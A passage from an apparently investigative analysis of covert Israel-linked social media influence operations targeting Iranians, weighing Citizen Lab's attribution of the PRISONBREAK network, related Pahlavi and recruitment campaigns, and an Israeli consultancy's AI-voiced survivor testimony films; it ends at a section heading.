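Promoting Pahlavi would not necessarily help to bring down the government. Raz Zimmt, an Iran specialist at the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv, told the newspapers that Iranians wanted change but that restoring the monarchy was not a popular demand. In his view, the campaign supported Khamenei's claim that Israel and America wanted to turn Iran back into a client state. Pahlavi may not have been the Israeli government's only candidate. DW recounts reports from 2026 that Israeli officials explored installing Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, a former president of the Islamic Republic, as a figurehead, and that the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, oversaw some of the contacts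 himself.

### What connects the two campaigns

| | PRISONBREAK | Pahlavi campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators | Citizen Lab and Clemson University | Haaretz and TheMarker |
| Main evidence | Posts and account data | Five sources with direct knowledge |
| Main aim | Get Iranians to revolt | Promote Pahlavi as Iran's next ruler |
| Platforms | X | X and Instagram |
| Likely operator | An Israeli agency or a contractor working closely with it | A private body in Israel with government support |

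The main reported link is that some PRISONBREAK accounts also used the hashtag #KingRezaPahlavi and shared Pahlavi's speeches, according to Dawn. Dawn does not report how many accounts did this or how often. Pahlavi has real supporters who use monarchist slogans, and anyone posing as an Iranian opponent of the government might copy them. The PRISONBREAK operators' main messages did not include a call for a new king.

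An account that belonged to both campaigns would link them more strongly. The only candidate is @KarNiloufar, which may have been the account of the supposed Iranian woman in the Pahlavi campaign who invited other women to a Telegram group. If so, the same people probably ran at least part of both operations.

Fittarelli and colleagues did not attribute the Pahlavi campaign to the PRISONBREAK operators. Even so, the two investigations came out together, both concerned fake Iranians and both pointed to Israel, so it is easy to see how they became confused:

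- L'Orient Today assigns Citizen Lab's 50 or so accounts to the Pahlavi campaign.
- OECD's *AI-Driven Disinformation Campaign Promotes Reza Pahlavi on Social Media* (2025), an incident record with an AI-generated summary, cites both investigations as evidence of a single Israeli-funded campaign.
- NIAC's *Engineered Fear* presents the Evin video and the promotion of Pahlavi as parts of one operation. NIAC is the National Iranian American Council, an advocacy group in Washington.
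- Middle East Forum's *When Information Warfare Actually Works*, by the think tank's director, Gregg Roman, blames Gamliel for everything, including the posts about Evin.

Roman's version is the most misleading because it holds Gamliel responsible for PRISONBREAK, when the minister's reported connection is with a different campaign. There is no public evidence that she had anything to do with PRISONBREAK. Roman also writes that researchers identified the network "within weeks", but the accounts had been posting regularly for more than eight months before Citizen Lab exposed them.

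The confusion may also explain why Dawn and L'Orient Today mention AI-generated profile photos and Citizen Lab does not. The photos may have come from the Pahlavi campaign.

### The accounts in the Israeli election

In October 2026 Haaretz reported that dozens of accounts that had promoted Pahlavi were helping Netanyahu in the Israeli election campaign. Palestine News Network's *حسابات مرتبطة بحملة ضد النظام الإيراني تروّج لنتنياهو* (2026) summarises the findings in Arabic. A company that analyses online activity examined about 1,600 accounts that promoted Pahlavi in 2025 and found that 185 had engaged with Netanyahu's accounts since the official election period began on 27 July.

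That is about 12%, which could be lower than the share among real monarchists who write about Israel, many of whom admire Netanyahu. To show that the figure is suspicious, the company would have needed to compare it with the figure for accounts it knew to be genuine. It is harder to explain why some of the accounts, which had posted as Iranian Pahlavi supporters, began commenting in Hebrew on Likud videos on Instagram, with phrases such as "only Likud, only Bibi". Anyone could do this with machine translation, but few Iranians would have a reason to.

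Another company examined reactions to an AI-generated clip in which Netanyahu plays a doctor treating three Israeli journalists for their "obsession". About 5,000 accounts engaged with it. Only a third were Israeli, and a third of the rest, roughly 1,100, seemed to be from Iran. That many Iranians are unlikely to have found the clip on their own, because it was in Hebrew and concerned a domestic Israeli quarrel. A seller of engagement could have supplied the same accounts to the Pahlavi campaign and then to someone who wanted to help Netanyahu, without either customer knowing about the other.

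Palestine News Network distinguishes between the two campaigns of 2025 but traces the suspicious accounts to both. It gives no separate count for PRISONBREAK, and its figure of 1,600 is for accounts that promoted Pahlavi. If Haaretz named even a few of the 53 accounts among Netanyahu's new supporters, that would be a more useful connection than a shared hashtag. A later Haaretz story, which Radio Farda's *هاآرتص* summarises in Persian, describes fake Iranian accounts urging Israelis to support Netanyahu on election day.

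### A former Mossad officer's account

*Secret Mossad branch revealed* (Ilnai, 2026), published in the newspaper Israel Hayom, contains the most direct statement that an Israeli agency runs fake accounts aimed at Iranians. Ilnai interviewed "O.", who founded the Mossad's influence operations branch in 2021 and led it until early 2026, and other unnamed sources.

The branch's mandate covered only Iran and Lebanon. O. first consulted advertisers, journalists and political campaigners, then set up a department to study public opinion in Iran, partly through polls inside the country. Before the war of 2026, the branch built what Ilnai calls a "poison machine" of fictitious social media accounts that spread information meant to destabilise the government. It also worked with real online influencers, some of them in Iran, and created others with AI.

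Ilnai describes the machine as preparation for the 2026 war, which leaves open whether it was running during the June 2025 war. He writes that regime change was not one of the Mossad's objectives in that earlier war, though the branch was already trying to make Iranians less afraid of their rulers. O. says his staff distributed the blurred photographs of Mossad agents in Iran that appeared within hours of the first strikes, to show Iranians that their government was neither all-knowing nor immune. Israeli journalists interpreted the photographs as self-promotion.

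One source told Ilnai that the Mossad, too, "had been working to influence young audiences and Pahlavi supporters." The source added that the protests of December 2025 surprised the service because they began in Tehran's bazaar, among the government's traditional supporters. Influencing Pahlavi's supporters does not necessarily mean promoting Pahlavi, and the source does not mention the private body that Haaretz and TheMarker investigated. The Mossad may have been running its own operation alongside that body's.

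O. is a better source than most anonymous officials because he describes work he led, but he also had reasons to exaggerate it. The Iranian government had survived the war, critics were calling the Mossad's plan to overthrow it a failure, and the agency's chief was about to leave office. O. also says many of his operations were meant to convince Iranians that Israel had penetrated their country, and an interview about secret influence networks could do the same.

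One of Ilnai's examples is a photograph of Rostam Ghasemi, a government minister, embracing a woman without a hijab in Malaysia. The opposition outlet Iran International published it in November 2022, and Ghasemi left the government within days. According to Ilnai, the Mossad had held the picture since 2011 and leaked it during the hijab protests. The publication and resignation are public record, but the account of the Mossad's role comes only from its own people.

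### Adverts for informants and defectors

Other Israeli-linked messages in Persian were meant to recruit people. In *Digital fragments unveil online campaign to flip Iranian nuclear scientists*, Poulson used Google's public record of adverts to find five Persian-language recruitment campaigns that ran across at least 19 countries. The journalist Lee Fang also published this investigation on his site as a guest post, so the two versions are one piece of evidence.

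One advert, which ran during the Twelve-Day War, linked directly to the Persian contact form on the Mossad's official website and advised people to turn on a VPN before clicking. Another showed a baby and promised a video about the child's future, but clicking opened a form that urged Iranians to help overthrow their government. Some adverts offered well-paid jobs at consulting firms that seem not to exist. Germany was the only country where all five campaigns ran, and Poulson thinks relatives of Iranian nuclear engineers there were a major target.

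Google listed the advertiser as a production company owned by an Atlanta comedian with no public record of commenting on the Middle East. He did not reply to Poulson. Google's listing identifies the account that placed the adverts, but not who supplied the money or whether somebody else was using the account. The link to mossad.gov.il is better evidence of who benefited, though anyone could pay for an advert that leads to somebody else's website.

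The baby advert's form also directed people to Blue Message, a campaign that sought defectors from Iran's security services and had accounts on Telegram and X. In January 2025 it released a polished two-minute film about a nuclear engineer who defects to Israel for the sake of his newborn child. On 18 June it told would-be recruits that they could use the Mossad's own form because of "special circumstances".

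Some X users suspected that Iranian counterintelligence ran Blue Message as a trap. This is plausible, since a list of volunteers would help a government hunting for spies. There is little sign that Blue Message attracted many people. Its Telegram channel had about 2,200 subscribers, and when Blue Message asked X users in October 2024 how many people had made contact, most voters chose "no one".

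These adverts show that somebody was addressing Iranians on Israel's behalf before and during the June war, but they otherwise have little in common with PRISONBREAK. The Mossad advert worked only if people knew it came from Israel, while the PRISONBREAK operators needed readers to take them for fellow Iranians.

### The study of 53,000 accounts

Zain and Mahmoud, who work at the Egyptian Center for Strategic Studies, describe a much larger study in the English edition of Al-Ahram, an Egyptian state-owned newspaper. The study mapped 53,000 Twitter accounts, most of which may well have been genuine.

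The figure comes from a report that the analysis firm Social Forensics published in July 2023. The firm identified about 213,000 accounts that had posted 1.5 million tweets over three months, an average of seven each. It then mapped who followed whom among the 53,000 accounts and found seven communities, one of them monarchist. It counted at least 3,434 inauthentic accounts that used pictures of crowns to suggest wide support for Pahlavi. Even if all of these were among the 213,000, they would be 1.6% of the total.

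NIAC paid for the study and was one of the main targets of the abuse the study describes. It favours diplomacy with Iran, and many monarchists regard it as a lobby for Tehran. NIAC had an interest in the conclusion that its critics were fake, though that does not make the counts wrong. Some of the signs of fake accounts would fit real people just as well. Nearly half of the accounts had fewer than 100 followers, as many ordinary users do. About 24% had joined after the death of Mahsa Amini in September 2022, when mass protests were bringing new people into Iranian politics online.

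The suggested link to Israel rests largely on @IsraelPersian, the Israeli government's official Persian-language account. Zain and Mahmoud report that it had follow relationships with a "large number" of accounts that Social Forensics considered inauthentic. The direction matters because anyone can follow a government account, while its staff choose which accounts it follows. @IsraelPersian had about 456,000 followers but followed only 345 accounts, so if the number of fakes was large, most of them would have to be followers. The 345 did include a group of monarchists, which shows that the staff sympathized with them. The firm did not claim to have proved that Israel directed the accounts.

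Its report also came too early to include PRISONBREAK's activity. The study is better evidence that fake monarchists were already common before either campaign exposed in 2025. Earlier research on Persian-language Twitter found many actors using bots in 2019 and 2020, which is a reason not to assume that one government was behind all the fake monarchists.

### How private firms work with governments

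The Pahlavi campaign and Citizen Lab's explanation of PRISONBREAK both raise the possibility that a private company worked for the Israeli state. CyberScoop, in an article reprinted by the Iranian newspaper Iran Daily, notes that Israel's government had reportedly used private industry before, in an influence campaign about the Gaza war.

Citizen Lab's *BlackCore's Influence Operations for Hire* (2026) describes how one such Israeli company operates. BlackCore ran a training programme in which government employees in Angola launched an influence operation under its supervision. The researchers could also see how the firm built fake profiles, amplified content, advertised its services and reported results to clients.

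In Angola, the client government's employees did at least some of the work themselves, using the company's methods. An investigator looking only at the accounts might recognize a commercial firm's habits and miss the government employees' involvement. A contractor can also follow a ministry's instructions so closely that its work looks like the ministry's.

Contractors may also buy engagement to improve their reports to clients. A client who wants to know whether a campaign is working will probably ask for views, likes and reposts, which a firm can buy even if they bring no new Iranian readers. This fits the signs of purchased reposts around @TelAviv_Tehran, although a government team that had to justify its budget would have the same motive.

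BlackCore also allegedly ran campaigns in France around the municipal elections of March 2026. Reuters reported on these in May, and Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, published two reports in June. Citizen Lab presents cases in Angola and France, which do not tie BlackCore to Iran, the Pahlavi campaign or PRISONBREAK. Reuters also mentioned campaigns in other countries without naming them, so the firm's full list of clients is not public.

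### What insider testimony adds

People who worked on a campaign can explain who hired them, what instructions they received and what the work was for, which researchers can rarely learn from account data. Researchers could not have learned from posting times that staff felt pressure to flatter a minister, and if they had noticed the accounts promoting Gamliel, they might have concluded that she was simply popular with monarchists. Insiders can also reveal a campaign before anyone has spotted its accounts.

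Readers can't check what the five anonymous sources say, and the accounts in Dawn, IBTimes UK and L'Orient Today mention no contract, payment record or internal message from the project. Anyone can recalculate the time of the Evin post from its ID, but for the claim about government money, readers have to trust the journalists and their sources.

The five sources may also not be independent. If they all worked in the same office, they could have heard about the funding from the same manager. Someone hired to write posts in Persian would know about the recruitment and daily instructions first hand, but might know about the money only from office talk. The testimony is therefore stronger on how the campaign worked than on who ultimately paid for it. Resentment at having to promote Gamliel may have biased some staff, but it could just as well have given them a reason to tell the truth.

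The most useful evidence would combine insider testimony with traces left by the accounts. If a former employee gave researchers a list of accounts, the researchers could check whether those accounts shared email domains, active hours or software, and whether a payment record matched the dates on which they became active. Haaretz and TheMarker came closest to this by comparing their sources' statements with the behaviour of the accounts around Gamliel. No insider has publicly described the work on PRISONBREAK, so researchers have to infer who employed its operators from what they posted and when.

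## Weighing who was responsible

No insider has described the work on PRISONBREAK, and outsiders cannot see X's internal records, so Fittarelli and colleagues had to infer who ran the network from its posts and accounts. They rated three possibilities:

- **Israel: high likelihood.** A government agency ran the operation, either alone or through a contractor under its close supervision.
- **The United States: medium-high likelihood.** An unidentified American agency "could theoretically also be behind the activity".
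- **Another government: low likelihood.**

They stressed that they could not attribute the network conclusively.

The ratings make more sense as judgements of how well each explanation fits the evidence, because they can't be ordinary probabilities. Only one explanation can be true unless two governments worked together, so if the chance that Israel was responsible is well above half, the chance for America must be well below half, which "medium-high" would not normally describe. Citizen Lab did not say how likely it thinks it is that Israel was responsible.

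Fittarelli and colleagues also vary in how strongly they link the operation to Israel. They write in their key findings that an Israeli agency or a contractor it supervises is "directly conducting the operation", but in their conclusions that the preparation and timing suggest "some kind of connection to the Israeli state". A private group that took Israeli money but no instructions would fit only the second description.

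Not all writers have kept to this wording. Schneier (2025), in *AI-Enabled Influence Operation Against Iran*, summarised the finding fairly as "probably conducted by Israel". Dawn wrote "very likely". CyberScoop used "likely" in its headline but called the network "Israeli-backed" without qualification in its first sentence. NIAC went furthest, writing that investigators "traced the networks back to private contractors tied to the Israeli government", although Citizen Lab did not trace PRISONBREAK to any contractor.

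### The ten items of evidence

Fittarelli and colleagues compared the explanations using Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. Richards Heuer developed the method at the CIA and explained it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). He gave more weight to evidence against an explanation than to evidence for it, because the same fact often supports several explanations. In his example, a doctor can infer from a high temperature that a patient is ill, but not which illness the patient has.

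The table gives Citizen Lab's marks. "Either" means that the item could be consistent or inconsistent with the explanation.

| | Evidence | Israel | United States | Another government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Prior knowledge of Israeli military action | Consistent | Either | Inconsistent |
| E2 | Posts synchronised with Israeli military action | Consistent | Either | Inconsistent |
| E3 | Professional use of AI to make sophisticated video | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
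| E4 | Consistent use of Persian, written and spoken | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| E5 | Explicit calls for an uprising | Consistent | Consistent | Either |
| E6 | Coordination with an account that promotes Israel | Consistent | Either | Inconsistent |
| E7 | Activity began the day before Donald Trump's second inauguration | Consistent | Either | Either |
| E8 | Posting times fit a working day in the Middle East | Consistent | Either | Consistent for some governments |
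| E9 | Resembles other campaigns of the time attributed to Israel | Consistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
| E10 | Israel's foreign minister posted the Evin video an hour later and never retracted it | Consistent | Either | Inconsistent |
| | **Inconsistent marks** | **0** | **1** | **5** |

E3 and E4 have the same mark in every column, so they don't help distinguish the three explanations. Heuer advised analysts to remove such items from the table. E3 and E4 do make a lone amateur who knows no Persian less likely, but nobody had proposed that explanation. "Sophisticated" is also an overstatement, since the operation released a music video in which a famous singer's tattoo appears twice.

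### How much the scores depend on a few choices

E1 and E2 are largely one fact counted twice. No leaked plan or message shows that the operators knew about the Evin strike (E1), so Fittarelli and colleagues inferred it from the timing of the posts (E2).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst initially thinks Israel and some other operator are equally likely to be responsible, then decides that the timing is four times as likely if Israel was responsible as if the other operator was. The chance that Israel was responsible rises from 50% to 80%. If the analyst then counts the timing again as evidence of foreknowledge, the chance rises to 94% without any new evidence.

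E9 is the only item marked against the United States being responsible, and that mark is doubtful. The web version of the report cites an investigation by Poulson and Lee Fang into Persian-language adverts that recruited for the Mossad. Those adverts make a second Israeli campaign more plausible, but they don't conflict with an American one, because two allies can run separate operations against the same enemy. "Either" would have been a better mark, and it would leave the United States, like Israel, with no marks against it.

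The written explanation also doesn't match the table. In the text, Fittarelli and colleagues call the foreign minister's post (E10), the promotion of a pro-Israeli account (E6) and the Middle Eastern working hours (E8) "inconsistent" with American responsibility, but in the table they mark all three as neutral.

The next table shows the number of inconsistent marks after each change, made separately.

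| Change | Israel | United States | Another government |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Merge E1 and E2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Treat E9 as neutral | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Mark E6, E8 and E10 as the text does | 0 | 4 | 5 |

The hypothesis that another government was responsible always ranks last, but Israel's lead over the United States ranges from zero to four marks, depending on choices that the researchers barely discuss.

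Two of the marks against another government are also open to question. Gideon Sa'ar, the foreign minister, could have found the Evin video on X no matter who had made it, so E10 fits a third country's forgery just as well as an Israeli one. E6 relies on the link to @TelAviv_Tehran, in which the researchers had only medium confidence. They write of PRISONBREAK's "explicit promotion" of that account but give no example.

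Israel's clean score partly reflects which evidence the table includes. Heuer told analysts to consider missing evidence as well, but the table has no row for the lack of any technical trace leading to Israel. It also omits the operation's crude mistakes and small audience, which are a little surprising for a state with Israel's resources.

### Did the operators know about the strike in advance?

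If the operators knew that Israel was about to bomb Evin, they almost certainly had a source inside the Israeli government or a close ally. No other evidence in the table points as directly to a state.

Fittarelli and colleagues argue that @KarNiloufar posted the fake video while the bombing was apparently still going on, and followed it with a professionally edited one within an hour of the last strike. They conclude that the operators had prepared the material and knew the strikes were coming. They concede that a professional group could conceivably have made everything quickly with no warning. When comparing the hypotheses, they call foreknowledge "more likely", but in their conclusions they call it "highly unlikely" that anyone without foreknowledge could have done this in time.

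The operators had between 13 and 48 minutes before the video went up at 12:05. The strikes began no earlier than 11:17, and another of the operators' accounts announced an explosion at Evin at 11:52.

Making the video would not have taken long. Old pictures of the gates were already online. In April 2025 Runway, an American AI company, advertised a model that could generate a ten-second video in about 30 seconds, and rival tools usually needed a few minutes. The Evin video lasts six seconds. Someone who made such videos every day could plausibly have found a photograph, generated several versions, turned the best one black and white and posted it within 20 minutes. They could easily have done this in 48 minutes, but 13 would have been tight.

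This is an estimate, and nobody seems to have published a timed reconstruction. A researcher could do one fairly easily by giving an experienced video maker the news of the strike and the tools of June 2025, then timing how long a comparable fake takes to make.

The operators could also have made the video earlier without knowing the date of any attack. Evin is Iran's most notorious political prison, and a team trying to start a revolt had an obvious use for footage of its gates blowing open. They could have kept the clip ready for a real strike, a riot or a rumour. The quick posting would then show that they had prepared, but not that they knew when an attack was coming. Fittarelli and colleagues do not distinguish between these possibilities.

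The video got one thing right, since the bombing did destroy the main gate. A forger with access to the target list would have known to show the gate, but one who was guessing would probably have chosen it too, because it is the part of the prison that appears in news photographs and there are few usable pictures of the inside.

The second video is weaker evidence, because a competent editor would not have needed a warning from the air force to make it in time. It was online by about 13:18, nearly an hour and a half after the network first mentioned an explosion, and the operators could have had its footage of abused detainees on file for months.

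The accounts gave the assurance that "the attack will end now" along with their calls to march, after the bombing had stopped. Anyone nearby could have noticed the quiet by then, so the assurance didn't require inside information.

@TelAviv_Tehran's own AI video of the prison on fire, posted at 12:09, can support arguments for or against foreknowledge. If one team made both videos, it had twice the work to do in the same time, which makes advance preparation more likely. If two teams made them separately, at least one more group produced a video that quickly, which weakens the argument that such speed requires foreknowledge.

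Outside the Evin attack, anybody following the news could have produced the synchronisation in E2. The network spread scenes of chaos on 13 June, the day the war began. Israel had started bombing in the early morning, and one of the network's accounts, @Eldenminareza, posted at 13:45 Tehran time, going by the post's ID.

The timing at Evin makes foreknowledge of the strike plausible, and perhaps more likely than not given the other signs of Israeli involvement, but it is too strong to call the alternative "highly unlikely". The New York Times mentioned posts from the hours before the strike but did not quote them. If somebody produced those posts and linked them to the network, they would change this assessment.

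### The American alternative

The United States had the skills, and by 23 June it had a motive. On 22 June it had bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Trump had posted in support of regime change. American operators had also tried something similar before. A reader commenting under Schneier's post mentioned research by the Stanford Internet Observatory on fake accounts aimed at Iran. In August 2022 the Observatory and Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks, described a set of covert pro-Western accounts, some of which wrote in Persian. Meta had traced its part of the set to the United States. America's own record of such campaigns is another reason to doubt E9.

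Fittarelli and colleagues argue that Israel might not have told Washington about the Evin strike, since American officials apparently had no warning when Israel attacked Hamas leaders in Doha in September 2025. The comparison is poor because Qatar hosts a major American base, so Israel had good reason to expect Washington to object, while Iran was an enemy that the two countries were bombing together.

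The network's activity before the war is better evidence against the American explanation. It was already urging revolt in the spring of 2025, when Trump's government was negotiating with Tehran over the nuclear programme. Governments sometimes negotiate with a state and undermine it at the same time, but an exposed campaign for revolution could have wrecked the talks. An American agency also had little reason to coordinate with an account devoted to friendship between Tel Aviv and Tehran.

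The starting date is more informative than E7 suggests. Fittarelli and colleagues connect 19 January 2025 with Trump's inauguration the next day, but they don't explain why that fits Israel better than America. Although almost any date can be matched with some event, and a ceasefire in Gaza also began that day, two other facts about the date make Israel more likely. It was Joe Biden's last full day in office, when an American agency was unlikely to begin a campaign that the next president might cancel. It was also a Sunday, which starts the working week in Israel but is a day off in Washington.

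One Sunday is weak evidence, and Iranians work on Sundays too. The operators also posted on the evening of Friday 20 June, after the Jewish Sabbath had begun, but Israel was at war and its security services would have worked through the Sabbath.

The working hours are less of a problem for the American explanation than the report's text implies. They rule out an ordinary office day in Washington, but American staff or contractors could have worked from Qatar, which is in the same time zone as Israel in summer, so the neutral mark in the table seems right.

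### Private groups, exiles and Iran itself

All three of Citizen Lab's explanations involve a government. None covers a private company, a wealthy supporter of Israel or an exiled opposition group acting on its own initiative.

A private group would fit most of the ten items. It could have AI skills, fluent Persian and a wish for revolution, and it might admire Israel enough to cooperate with @TelAviv_Tehran. Sa'ar could have found its video as easily as anyone else's. Only foreknowledge of the strike would be hard to explain, so the case for ruling out a private group depends heavily on the uncertain argument that the operators had it.

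Exiles have been linked to such operations before. In 2021 Facebook removed a network of fake accounts it linked to the Mojahedin-e Khalq, an Iranian opposition group with a base in Albania. PRISONBREAK's busiest hours, 06:00 to 15:00 UTC, are 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. in Albania in summer, which fits an office day at least as well as Israel's 9 to 6. But some PRISONBREAK accounts reportedly called for Reza Pahlavi to be king, and the Mojahedin-e Khalq fought his father and opposes the monarchy. Monarchist exiles would be better candidates, and they live in many time zones.

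A private group would also have needed money. Running 53 accounts during office hours for more than eight months probably takes several paid staff, and this operation had few viewers to show a donor. A government is more likely to keep paying despite that, though rich exiles have also funded failing causes for years.

Haaretz and TheMarker reported that a private body worked on the separate Pahlavi campaign with indirect government support, an arrangement between a state operation and a private one. If PRISONBREAK was run in a similar way, Citizen Lab would be right about the Israeli connection but possibly wrong about close government supervision.

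Fittarelli and colleagues exclude Iran in a note to the table because it was the network's target. They should have assessed it in the table itself, since security services sometimes pose as the opposition to identify dissidents or to discredit them as foreign agents. Still, an Iranian agency is a very unlikely culprit, because it would have been taking an extraordinary risk by encouraging a bank run and chants of "Death to Khamenei" in the middle of a war.

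### For and against Israeli responsibility

The main argument that Israel ran the operation is that this explanation requires the fewest coincidences. Israel was bombing Iran, its army described Evin prison as a symbol of oppression, and its prime minister was publicly urging Iranians to stand up to their rulers. It also has Persian speakers, and its working hours roughly match the operation's activity. An American agency would have had to jeopardise its own government's talks, while a third country or private group would have needed either a leak from the Israeli military or the ability to make a video very quickly.

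Reporting since October 2025 makes the Israeli explanation more plausible. Security sources told The Jerusalem Post that AI was a major focus of a large new Mossad department that worked on influence operations. O., the founder of the Mossad's influence branch, told Ilnai that moving into a new country would take at least a year of studying the audience and building infrastructure. Accounts registered in 2023, two years after the branch began, and activated in 2025 would fit that way of working, but somebody could also have bought them from a dealer.

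None of this reporting mentions PRISONBREAK or the Evin video, and some of its dates don't fit PRISONBREAK's timeline well. *Mossad's Iran regime-change gamble reaches its moment of truth* (Ilnai, 2026) dates the Mossad's "poison machine" to the months before the war of February 2026, but PRISONBREAK had been posting regularly since January 2025. The Mossad may have built the later system on existing accounts, or the two may be unrelated.

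Israel's aims in June 2025 are also less clear than the case for its responsibility assumes. Regime change was not among the Mossad's objectives in that war, but Ilnai writes in his earlier article that the gamble on it was already visible. O. recalls having to persuade colleagues that it was even possible. According to Ynetnews, Benjamin Netanyahu came to treat the fall of the Iranian government as a supreme goal after the Hamas attack of October 2023, while army leaders thought Israel could do very little to bring it about. An opportunity seemed to open only after the Twelve-Day War.

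A divided government could still have produced PRISONBREAK. One agency might have tried a cheap campaign that others thought pointless, or a ministry might have hired a contractor. Either would help explain the poor workmanship, since a Mossad branch that commissioned opinion polls inside Iran should have been able to do better than a June video showing a prison with winter shrubs and a protest song that got 466 views. These divisions make it harder to guess which part of the state was responsible, and Citizen Lab was sensible not to try.

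No physical or financial evidence connects the accounts to Israel, which is the biggest weakness in the case. All the evidence is circumstantial, and several pieces of it would look the same if the operators merely sympathized with Israel.

There seems to be no detailed published rebuttal of the attribution, and no Israeli denial or admission. The Israeli embassy in Washington did not immediately respond when CyberScoop asked for comment. Governments rarely discuss covert operations, so Israel's silence is very weak evidence either way. The lack of a rebuttal also adds little support for the attribution, since most articles about the report repeated its findings without testing them.

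Israeli involvement remains the best explanation for PRISONBREAK. The evidence for an Israeli connection is stronger than the evidence that an Israeli agency directly controlled the operation, and it is a serious possibility that a private group ran it with Israeli backing.

### Records that could settle the question

Firmer attributions usually rely on other evidence, such as a company's digital infrastructure or a platform's user records. After Reuters reported on the Israeli company BlackCore in May 2026, Citizen Lab examined the firm's infrastructure and identified a BlackCore campaign in Angola. Two of the PRISONBREAK researchers, Alberto Fittarelli and Maia Scott, worked on that study with John Scott-Railton. In 2024 Meta and OpenAI, which could look at their own users' records, both named STOIC, a Tel Aviv company, as the source of much of a campaign about the Gaza war.

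Outside researchers can't do that on X, and Fittarelli and colleagues blame the platforms' restrictions for the lack of a conclusive answer. Wider access to public posts would have helped them find more accounts and earlier copies of videos. But the most useful records are private, so X would have to examine them itself or disclose them.

| Record X probably holds | What it could show | What it might leave open |
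|---|---|---|
| Full email addresses | Who registered the shared domain | Whether a dealer sold the accounts |
| Login addresses | Where the operators worked, if they ever forgot to use a VPN | Whether they worked for the state |
| Device and browser data | Whether the same computers ran @TelAviv_Tehran or staff members' own accounts | Who employed the staff |
| Payments for subscriptions or adverts, if any | A cardholder or company | Whether somebody else reimbursed them |
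| Upload and scheduling times | Whether the Evin video was ready before the first bomb | Who made it |

The last row could resolve the foreknowledge argument. X's website lets users schedule a post, and X records when a user uploads a video. If @KarNiloufar's video reached X's servers before 11:17 on 23 June, the operators had it ready before the attack. If they had also scheduled the post for a time during the strikes, that would be close to proof that they knew the plan. An upload at 12:05 would not settle the question, because the operators could have had the file for weeks.

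Researchers may not need X's help with part of this. X gives uploaded videos their own ID numbers, which appear to use the same time-based format as post IDs. Anyone with an archived copy of the post that includes the video's address could try to calculate from the ID when the upload began. Fittarelli and colleagues do not report doing so.

The login and device records would be the best evidence of who the operators were, but they might lead only to a private company. David Agranovich, who worked on disrupting such campaigns at Meta, told CyberScoop that commercial firms give governments an extra layer of concealment by hiding the client. To identify the client, investigators would need a contract, a payment record or a witness from inside the firm.

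## Generative AI for Good and its AI-voiced testimonies

Generative AI for Good is a Tel Aviv consultancy whose films use AI-generated faces to present the testimony of survivors of wartime sexual violence. It operates publicly under its own name, and its founder, Shiran Mlamdovsky Somech, explains its methods at conferences and in interviews. No evidence found so far ties it to PRISONBREAK.

On 21 April 2026, an X user accused the group of making "AI-generated portrayals of Iranian 'victims' to stir support for regime change". IBTimes UK embedded the post in an article about PRISONBREAK but gave no evidence linking the group to the operation. The main uncertainty about PRISONBREAK is who ran its accounts. The makers of the group's films are known, and the dispute is over whether the women in them exist and gave the testimonies attributed to them.

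### The founder's earlier campaigns

Mlamdovsky Somech worked in media and technology until she met a survivor of domestic violence and wondered whether technology could "give a voice to the women who didn't survive", as she told The Jerusalem Post. Her first campaign, "Listen to My Voice", animated pictures of women whose partners had murdered them, so that the women seemed to tell their own stories. In *Generative AI for Good*, a 2025 interview with the Israeli technology news site CTech, she describes her method as using "what people refer to as a deep fake" to do good.

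After the Hamas attack of October 2023, her work turned to the hostages. In the "Be Their Voice" videos, AI voices speaking as two Israeli children held in Gaza asked to come home. Hostages' families took part, according to CTech.

The people on screen in these two campaigns had not spoken the words. The women were dead and the children were captives, so somebody else must have written most or all of the lines. *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems*, a paper on AI and Holocaust testimony, treats testimony as a person's first-hand recollection of their history. By that standard, the early films were dramatisations. The newer films would count as testimony if the words are the survivors' own, but the same company has made both kinds, so viewers can fairly ask which kind they are watching.

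### The Geneva launch

Generative AI for Good launched the testimony project, "Hearing Their Voices", with the Kigali Genocide Memorial and the United Nations Institute for Training and Research (UNITAR) on 9 December 2025 at the Palais des Nations, the UN's Geneva headquarters. UNITAR's concept note for the event, *AI for Peace* (2025), lists co-sponsors including Microsoft, Save Ukraine and We are not Weapons of War, a group that works against sexual violence in conflict.

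The setting made the films look more official than they were. The Jerusalem Post wrote that AI had altered the faces of five survivors so that they could "testify to the UN", which makes the screening sound like a formal hearing. UNITAR, a training institute, listed the event's aims in its note as giving survivors a voice, demonstrating "AI for empathy and peace" and bringing organisations together. The note does not mention checking the testimonies.

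The keynote speaker at the launch was Sheikh Muafak Tarif, the spiritual leader of Israel's Druze, a religious minority that also lives in Syria. He appealed for international action over the killing of Druze in Syria's Sweida province, and told Reuters that American help for Syria's minorities could reduce Israel's need for military operations there, according to Ynetnews.

### How a testimony film is made

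The JC (2025), a British Jewish newspaper, and the project's suppliers describe roughly this process:

1. A survivor gives an account in their own language.
2. The film-makers replace the survivor's face with an AI-generated one, known as an avatar.
3. A synthetic voice speaks an English translation in the first person, imitating the tone and emotion of the original. ElevenLabs, a company that sells AI voices, provided the technology free of charge.
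4. The film-makers combine the result with real footage from the conflict.

They do not always follow all four steps. Mlamdovsky Somech said in April 2026 that the words and the testimony are real, that the voice sometimes is too, and that "only the face is AI-based", according to Ynet's *Oct. 7 sexual violence was ‘not random, but a real strategy’*. That last claim is wrong when the voice is also synthetic.

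A film's faithfulness to the testimony depends most on the translation, which viewers cannot check unless the film-makers release the original recording or a transcript. ElevenLabs' *Supporting protected survivor testimony at the United Nations* states that the technology is designed to preserve meaning, but a generated voice sounds just as convincing when the translation is bad.

The real footage can also mislead. It may show that soldiers attacked a town, but not that they attacked this particular woman. Viewers who see it next to her account may think it confirms what she describes.

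ElevenLabs also goes too far in claiming that the voices eliminate the risk of recognition. One film shown in Geneva presents a 14-year-old Druze girl from Sweida, called Nour or Noor in the press, who said that armed men raped her in her home in July. The film conceals her face, but her age, the place, the month and the number of gunmen could let a neighbour identify her.

Press reports of her account differ. Ynetnews wrote that she described three rapists, two in Syrian army uniforms and one from Islamic State, while The Jerusalem Post mentioned only a masked member of Islamic State. The Post may have left out the other two, but a published transcript would let readers check.

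### Maral's testimony

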